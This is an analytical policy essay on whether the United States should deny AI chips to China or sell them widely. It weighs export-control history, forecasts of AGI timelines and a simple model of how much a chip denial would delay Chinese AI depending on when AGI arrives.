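# Choosing between AI chip denial and global diffusion under uncertainty about AGI timelines

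## What are chip denial and chip diffusion?

Chip denial and chip diffusion are opposing policies on the export of American AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Under denial, the United States withholds its advanced chips from China and from countries through which they might reach China. Under diffusion, it sells chips and the systems built on them as widely as it can, to win market share and make foreign customers dependent on American technology. The strongest version includes sales to China. US policy since October 2022 has mixed the two in changing proportions.

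Whether denial or diffusion is the better choice depends a good deal on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Suppose that denial would set China back by three years. If AGI is two years away, that delay could decide who has it first. If AGI is twenty years away, China may well have its own full chip industry by then, and American firms will have given up two decades of sales to China. Governments have to choose a chip policy without knowing the date, and forecasts of it, known as timelines, vary widely.

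The interests that count in this bet are those of a US decision-maker, who wants security, prosperity and influence for the country and also wants to avoid an AI disaster. Counting other interests could change the answer. *Diffuse and Democratize*, published by Georgetown Law, argues that smaller states become structurally dependent on whoever controls AI infrastructure. An American official may see that dependence as a benefit of diffusion, while an official in Jakarta would probably see it as a drawback. Someone who weighed all countries equally might care less about who leads than about how carefully the leader proceeds.

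### The chips and who makes them

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Many of these multiplications can run at the same time, so a processor with thousands of simple arithmetic units does them far faster than an ordinary computer's processor, which has a few versatile ones. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw video-game images. A good AI chip also needs memory that supplies data quickly, and it needs fast links to other chips because a large training run uses many thousands of them. The industry calls this processing power compute. Developers need compute both for training and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer queries.

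US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a chip at the centre of the dispute over China, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

Only a few firms can make such chips, and they all depend on other companies. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of those on sale outside China. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines from a few Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and the fast memory comes mainly from South Korea. Each step takes billions of dollars and decades of know-how, which keeps newcomers out. China has designers such as Huawei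 and manufacturers such as SMIC, but as Sam Winter-Levy wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), its yields of advanced chips were then low and its output was too small to meet its own needs.

The US government controls exports of chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, has written separate rules for finished chips, chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The government could therefore let China buy chips while denying it the means to make them.

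### How an export licence works

Whether an American company needs a licence to send an AI chip abroad depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that an exporter needs a licence to supply a Chinese-headquartered company even when the buyer is in another country.

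If the company needs a licence, the bureau and other agencies judge its application against a published standard. That standard can be a presumption of approval, under which applicants normally get the licence; case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each sale on its facts; or a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse the licence. The standard for the same chip can differ by country. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations that fell under the licence requirement, and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

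Much of the dispute over chips is about which licensing standard should apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. To qualify, a seller must show, among other things, that the exports will not delay orders from American customers, that an independent US laboratory will test samples before shipment, and that the buyer will screen remote users. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default. A count of refused licences would therefore understate how much trade a presumption of denial prevents.

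### China and everyone else

"Denial" and "diffusion" each cover two decisions, what to sell to China and what to sell to third countries such as the Gulf states, India or Malaysia. A government can decide these differently, and many people want it to, though the two are often argued about as if they were one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, credits export controls with giving the United States more time in its competition with China, and wants it to use that time to embed American chips and models across the world. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* contains a similar proposal to add active promotion abroad to the existing controls on China.

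American policy in 2026 has been somewhat split in this way. In July the United States gave the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced computing items. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the move to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran and to revenue for American firms. China's access to the most advanced chips did not change.

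Still, a government that is serious about denying chips to China ends up restricting sales to countries with which it has no quarrel. A chip sold to a firm in Singapore can be shipped on to China, and a Chinese developer can rent time on a chip in Malaysia over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from South-East Asian data centres and is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

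### US policy from 2022 to 2026

Despite its name, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited the spread of chips, though less strictly for close allies than for other countries. People who favour diffusion mostly disliked it.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: The bureau revised the performance thresholds and extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to many more countries, some of them in the Middle East.
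- January 2025: The Biden administration, in its last days, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.
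- January 2026: The bureau put H200-class chips for China under case-by-case review.
- November 2026: The bureau imposed licence requirements on chips for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies and on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes this history as a clear long-term expansion of controls, though "in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the November rule, which defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. The description fits the preceding winter less well, because the range of chips that China might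 be able to buy grew then. The Cipher Brief read the conditional sales to China as a hedge to keep some leverage through controlled access, and reported critics' fear that American companies might finance the rivals who would replace them.

Members of the administration have also disagreed with each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. A week earlier, according to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

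### Control, diffusion and leverage

In December 2024, after dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States and abroad, Winter-Levy divided the strategies in the American debate into control, diffusion and leverage. This is still the most useful classification of the debate. Winter-Levy calls the groupings crude, and they concern third countries more than China, so they do not exactly match denial and diffusion as pure policies.

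Advocates of control would limit advanced AI to a small group of countries: the United States, its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), allies in the supply chain such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other democracies. They would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The best-known statement of this position is a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected breakthroughs within a few years that would upset the balance of power. On that view, a data centre in the Gulf is a liability because the host state could steal the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) or seize the building, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some advocates also argue on safety grounds that a race among four or five powers leaves each of them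 less room for careful testing than a race between two.

Supporters of diffusion think that hoarding will fail and that attempting it will do harm. American firms may have no lasting advantage, and if so, controls mainly drive customers to foreign competitors, as US restrictions on commercial satellites may have done. Switching suppliers is hard, so whoever enters a market first has an advantage. Supporters also make the political argument that AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them. Many care most about software. Almost all oppose controls on models, but some accept limited controls on chips, so someone can support diffusion in Winter-Levy's sense without wanting to sell Nvidia's best chips to China.

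Leverage means selling chips on conditions beyond payment. In the narrow version, which Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed, buyers would accept security standards, report AI incidents and check who uses their data centres. In a broader version, the US government would trade chips for almost anything it wants, from a buyer's agreement to avoid Huawei to military basing rights. Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42 went ahead after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule also had a strong element of leverage. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as an attempt to balance control, promotion of US products and bargaining power with individual countries.

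Bargaining is difficult because it takes time and requires a correct estimate of how badly the buyer needs the chips. If Washington asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology, and if it asks for too much, the buyer may turn to China. Washington's bargaining power also shrinks as Chinese production grows.

### Who has argued for what

The clearest public clash over sales to China itself came at a Washington summit in September 2025, reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for denial, saying that chips may be the only advantage the United States has left and that selling them to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, measured success by market share, which favours sales everywhere, including China. Lisa Su, chief executive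 of AMD, wanted to keep the most advanced chips under control but also to spread an American "AI stack", the chips and the software that runs on them.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", have also made the case for market share. Huang argued that controls leave the Chinese market to Huawei and push China to build what it can no longer buy. Sacks argued that the winner is the country whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. Huang, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan have all since left their posts. Sacks gave up the White House role in early 2026, and Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported Krishnan's departure in June. In November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

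Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made partner nations an offer that falls under the third-country decision. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* quotes him on the infrastructure American companies would supply: "They build it; it's yours." The offer is in tension with the hope of making customers dependent, because a country that really owns and runs its own data centres is harder to pressure.

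Companies in this debate tend to believe in the policy that serves their commercial interests. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips. Winter-Levy calls some of the industry's opposition to controls self-serving, which seems right, but we can infer little from that about whether the opposition is mistaken.

### Timelines as a dividing line

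Winter-Levy found that the control and diffusion camps often start from different assumptions about how soon, and how suddenly, AI will become transformative. "Transformative" is a looser term than AGI, and Winter-Levy gives no date for it. People who expect an abrupt breakthrough in the next few years think that even briefly delaying a rival could be very valuable. Advocates of diffusion sometimes expect AI to behave like electricity, a general-purpose technology that takes decades to spread through economies and armies. In that case, how widely a country uses AI matters more than an early lead in inventing it. They cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mainly shrank the market for British manufacturers.

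An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) traces Amodei's case for controls to a prediction that transformative AI will emerge within two to three years, and raises the question of what China's own chip industry will look like when it does. The value of denial therefore depends on two uncertain dates, and denial is most valuable if AGI arrives before China becomes self-sufficient in chips.

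Timelines do not fully explain people's positions on denial. Winter-Levy drew the observation from interviews rather than a count of opinions, and qualified it with "often" and "sometimes". A person could expect AGI very soon and still oppose denial because they think smugglers and cloud providers will defeat it. It is just as coherent to support denial for ordinary military reasons while expecting AGI late or never. Those were the official reasons at the start, when the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the October 2022 controls by citing the use of advanced chips in weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance.

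## How uncertain is the arrival date of AGI?

Some forecasters expect AGI in 2027, others in the 2050s or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Early in 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047. Estimates from all these methods had moved earlier over the previous five years. Evidence from autumn 2026 has led some forecasters to move their estimates earlier still, although outsiders cannot check the most important part of that evidence.

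### Surveys and prediction platforms

The 2047 median comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025. Respondents gave an even chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, would exist by that date. That is a harder target than AGI, which has to do only most economically valuable work. In a similar survey in 2022, the median was 2060, so the estimate moved thirteen years earlier between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also predates the reasoning models and coding agents of the next three years, so it is weak evidence of what respondents would answer now.

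In the same survey, the median estimate for when AI would fully automate labour was 2116, 69 years later. Some of that gap is reasonable, because full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, but adoption is unlikely to explain all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

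Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine the forecasts of many participants and score them for accuracy. The Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The platform has a good record on short-term questions, and its forecasters can respond to new models without waiting for an annual survey. But Metaculus defines AGI by specific tests so that the question can be settled, and an AI might pass those tests before it could do most people's jobs. The median date is therefore probably too early for AGI in the economic sense.

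*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. Their shared shift toward earlier dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all react to the same model releases and many of them read one another.

### Models and trend lines

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model starts from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra used this to estimate how much computation developers would need to train a comparable AI, then projected when they could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, and later analysts who put newer trends into such models got dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the result by decades.

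The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries instead to model how AI speeds up AI research. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a version of the forecast that anyone can work out by hand. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers today, and U the factor at which the Automated Coder arrives. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

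d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. If u, the present speed-up, is only 1.2, the date moves just a year later, to May 2029. That value is the top of the range found by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in a study that METR itself thought biased downward. An error in the starting point therefore matters fairly little in this formula, and much less than whether the doubling continues.

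METR also maintains the best-known trend line, which tracks the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models. A task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours is a little over six doublings beyond 27 hours. AI would reach that horizon in autumn 2028 at the recent pace, or in mid-2030 at the older one.

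The slope of this trend is more trustworthy than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. No one knows which horizon would amount to AGI, and Lifland and colleagues concede that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds even to the Automated Coder.

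### The evidence of late 2026

The evidence that most changed forecasters' views was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

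Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software research must be going perhaps two to three times as fast. That research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If its output grows with the square root of each, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because new ideas are getting harder to find, which brings it close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report. Such self-reports deserve some suspicion, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

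If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%, so either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

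*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress similarly doubled in 2024, when the company began large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's doubling may instead be the same one-time gain, arriving a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further, and Cotra's extrapolation would fail.

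Recent data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, are similarly ambiguous. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suspects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A Swedish news report,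 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), says that broader indexes of capability showed no matching acceleration.

Tests of AI on real research suggest slower progress. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October, its agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

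In October, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models also fall short on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

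Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that showed acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily design automatic rewards. Most jobs also involve judgement that nobody can score quickly. How soon AGI arrives depends largely on whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work, and the autumn's evidence does not show whether it will. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasonably treats early automation of AI research as much more likely than before, but runaway acceleration afterwards as only moderately more likely, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

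### Slower effects

AGI could arrive early and still change the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the tests above.

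Some advocates of diffusion cite the precedent of electricity, which raised productivity in American factories only two to four decades after they began to adopt it. AI could spread faster, because a sufficiently capable system might help organisations to install it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that is weak evidence of deeper change, since trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory or an army.

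Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that forecasters often treat as one: when a developer first has a capability, when products and workplaces use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The distinction matters for policy, since participants in RAND's 2024 war games recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The windows used here (by the end of 2029, 2030 to 2035, and after 2035) refer to when a developer first has the capability.

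### Why nobody can score these forecasts

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing, although the data behind that finding are thin.

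Predictions about nearer events are easier to check. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 turned out about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. Benchmark results might therefore show in time which group understands progress better, though not reliably, because someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that AGI needs much more.

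Experts have misjudged single milestones badly. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of about 30% or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. By November 2026, as gw mentions, an OpenAI model had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Errors can also look larger than they are. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The November figure of 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, is close to the original prediction.

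Individual forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo shifted his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Forecasters are right to revise when the evidence changes, but export rules take months to write and factories take years to build, so a government that adjusted its chip policy to each revision would always be behind.

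Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a schedule that the industry worked to meet, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". OpenAI's March 2028 target could work similarly by attracting money and researchers to the goal. A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that make it wrong. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates partly to persuade companies and governments to pause, and a pause would make those dates wrong. For reasons like these, and because expecting AGI too early and expecting it too late are not equally harmful, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of scenarios rather than planning around one year.

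### From forecasts to probabilities

To compare chip policies we need a probability for each window, and most published forecasts give only a median or a single percentage. The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. If the median is m years away, the chance of AGI within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m).

The Metaculus median of 2033 was about seven years away in early 2026. Because the yearly chance is constant, a year without AGI doesn't change the chance in later years, and we can start counting in January 2027. The early window then ends after three years and the middle window after nine. The formula gives a 26% chance of AGI in the first three years and 59% over all nine, so the middle window gets 33% and the late window 41%. The survey's median was 24 years away in 2023, and the same steps give 8%, 15% and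 77% for the early, middle and late windows.

The low end of the range in the AI Futures Project's November forecast is a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, about fourteen months ahead. If the chance stayed at 35% for each later period of that length in which AGI had not yet arrived, the total would reach about 70% by the end of 2029. Only 3% would then remain for the years after 2035, which is too low. In August, Brendan Halstead still gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2050, and Eli Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A more sensible guess for the years after 2035 is 10%, which leaves 20% for the middle window, 2030 to 2035.

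Rounded to the nearest 5%, these are three defensible distributions:

| Distribution | Starting point | Early: by end of 2029 | Middle: 2030–2035 | Late: after 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 35% by end of 2027 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Medium | Median of 2033 | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Long | Median of 2047 | 10% | 15% | 75% |

The constant yearly chance of AGI is a crude assumption. Someone who thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs in sequence would assign less probability to the early window, even with the same median arrival date.

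The three starting points also forecast different events. The short distribution is for AI that can do all white-collar work, and it assumes that nobody slows development down. For office jobs, that standard is stricter than the one for AGI, but it leaves out physical jobs. The medium distribution uses the easier Metaculus tests, which biases its dates early, but the forecasters made their estimates before the autumn's evidence, which probably biases them late. No simple correction would make all three comparable.

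The long distribution is the hardest to defend as a reflection of current expert opinion, because it comes from 2023 answers about a stricter target. It still represents a serious position. Researchers such as Yann LeCun argue that today's language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance of it taking much longer. More sceptical researchers expect a new approach to take until the 2050s or later.

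## What does denying chips to China achieve, and how soon?

Denying chips to China weakens Chinese AI only after a delay. Refusing to sell chips affects new Chinese models after about one to two years, and refusing to sell chipmaking equipment affects them after about five. Denial that began in January 2027 would therefore achieve little if AGI arrived that year, and the most if it arrived around 2030. After that, the benefit would shrink as China made more of its own chips.

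All of this assumes that a frontier AI developer with fewer chips ends up with worse models, fewer running copies of them, or both. Larger training runs have produced better models for more than a decade, which is good evidence for the assumption but doesn't make it certain. If somebody found a way to train AGI on a small cluster, denial would achieve little at any date.

### From a refused sale to a weaker AI system

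Suppose that in January 2027 the US government refuses to let a Chinese developer buy 100,000 advanced chips. If the sale had gone ahead, the developer would have needed roughly 6 to 12 months to take delivery and install the chips in a data centre, and another 6 to 18 months to design, train and refine a model on them. The refusal therefore first results in a weaker model sometime between January 2028 and the middle of 2029. People who work on export controls usually round the lag between a refusal and its effect to one to two years.

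Chip denial limits deployment sooner, because an existing model can run on new chips as soon as they are switched on. From the second half of 2027, the developer in this example can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents than it could have with the denied chips. This loss matters even if Chinese models are as good as American ones, because a country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

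A sudden ban on chip sales can hurt China faster than a sudden opening can help it. The ban's effect comes sooner when the chips are about to ship and the data centre is ready for them. When sales are newly allowed, the buyer still has to place orders and find space and power.

China's existing chips will soon matter little compared with the chips it has yet to buy. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total will be 11 times today's in two years, and chips not yet installed will provide about 90% of it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, new chips would still provide 84% of it in two years.

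At the deployment step, denial limits how much AI China can run at home, but it does much less to keep Chinese models away from customers in countries like Brazil or Indonesia. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on any suitable chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

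### Why equipment controls take longer

Denying China chipmaking machines takes longer to affect AI than denying it chips. A factory first has to need the machine it can't get, then make fewer or worse chips, and the shortage then takes as long to affect AI systems as a denial of chips would. China lost access to the most advanced lithography machines in 2019, and by about 2023 the loss was clearly limiting what its manufacturer SMIC could produce. If the shortage affects AI systems one to two years after that, the whole process takes five or six years. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably take longer to work than controls on chips, but less time than controls on machines.

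An equipment control that begins in January 2027 would thus start to affect Chinese AI around 2032, in the middle window, which is too late to matter if AGI arrives in 2028. The effects of older equipment controls, however, are arriving now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

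Equipment controls are also easier to enforce than chip controls. They cover far fewer and much larger items, and a factory needs the supplier's engineers and spare parts for years after it buys a machine. Chip controls need constant enforcement, because each new generation is another chance for chips to leak through.

### The argument over timing

In 2025, a critic of chip policy argued that its supporters face a dilemma. If AGI arrives soon, the location of the chips is already settled, because new factories and power stations take most of a decade to make a difference. If AGI arrives late, controls will fail, because an export ban, like a large tax, changes prices without stopping the flow of goods, and China will have years to invest in its own industry. In a slow transition, the gains go to whoever uses AI best, just as the countries that industrialised with oil gained more from it than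 the companies that pumped it.

Defenders of controls replied that "soon" and "late" leave out the period that matters most. One argued that controls matter a great deal if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2035, because China is unlikely to catch up in chip manufacturing before then. An advantage in those years might also outlast them if better AI helps its owner design better chips and still better AI. Another defender gave the separate lags for chips and equipment described above. With those lags, a 2025 policy change on chips would affect Chinese models from 2027, and one on equipment would affect them from about 2030.

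The critic accepted that distinction and came to agree that Chinese companies can't easily replace chips they own with chips they rent. But the critic correctly pointed out that an equipment control whose effects begin in 2030 is useless to someone who expects AGI in 2029. So the critic's argument about early AGI was right for factories and equipment but wrong for chips, unless AGI is only a year or so away.

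The effect of chip denial is harder to judge if AGI arrives late. Controls do resemble a tax, but a tax can be large. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions through 2024 and 2025, at about $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. Chips should be easier to control than oil because so few firms can make them. It is also doubtful that using AI can be separated from owning chips, because every query needs a chip and the chip's owner decides whose queries come first. Still, none of the defenders of the controls showed that they would work for twenty years. Their case depends on China's factories staying well behind through the 2030s.

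The critic also argued that if AGI is very near, countries need above all to cooperate on keeping it under control, and that fights over hardware make cooperation harder. Better estimates of the lags can't resolve this objection, because it is about whether delaying China is worthwhile at all. An American official who fears an AI disaster more than a Chinese lead should take this objection seriously.

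### A benefit that rises and then falls

A rough calculation shows how the benefit depends on AGI's date. Let t be the number of years from January 2027 to AGI. Assume that a chip sold to China would take 1.5 years to affect its models, and that China's stock of chips would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, like the world's. Assume also that Chinese factories can replace none of the denied chips today, and that the share they can replace rises steadily until it reaches 100% after T years. For t between 1.5 and T, the share of the compute behind China's models that denial removes is

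(1 − 3.3^−(t − 1.5)) × (1 − t/T).

The first factor rises as denied chips make up a larger share of what China would have had, and the second falls as Chinese factories replace those chips.

| AGI arrives at the end of | China self-sufficient by end of 2035 (T = 9) | China self-sufficient by end of 2039 (T = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 35% | 38% |
| 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| 2030 | 53% | 66% |
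| 2032 | 33% | 54% |
| 2035 | 0% | 31% |

The benefit peaks around 2029 or 2030 in both columns. Moving self-sufficiency back by four years barely shifts the peak but greatly changes how much benefit is left in the 2030s. Reaching a view on denial therefore requires a precise forecast of Chinese chipmaking if one expects AGI in 2033, but not if one expects it in 2029.

The figures are too high in one respect, because they assume that no chips leak. They also leave out the effect of four years of earlier controls, because they compare denying chips with selling them only from January 2027 onwards. They count only training, but denial would also slightly reduce the number of AI systems China could run if AGI arrived at the end of 2027.

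The short distribution in the previous section assigns 70% to the early window. Half of that 70% falls before the end of 2027, when a new denial would have almost no effect on Chinese training, and the other half falls in 2028 and 2029, when the effect would be growing quickly. Very short timelines are therefore a weaker argument for new chip controls than timelines of three or four years, although people often cite them as the strongest argument.

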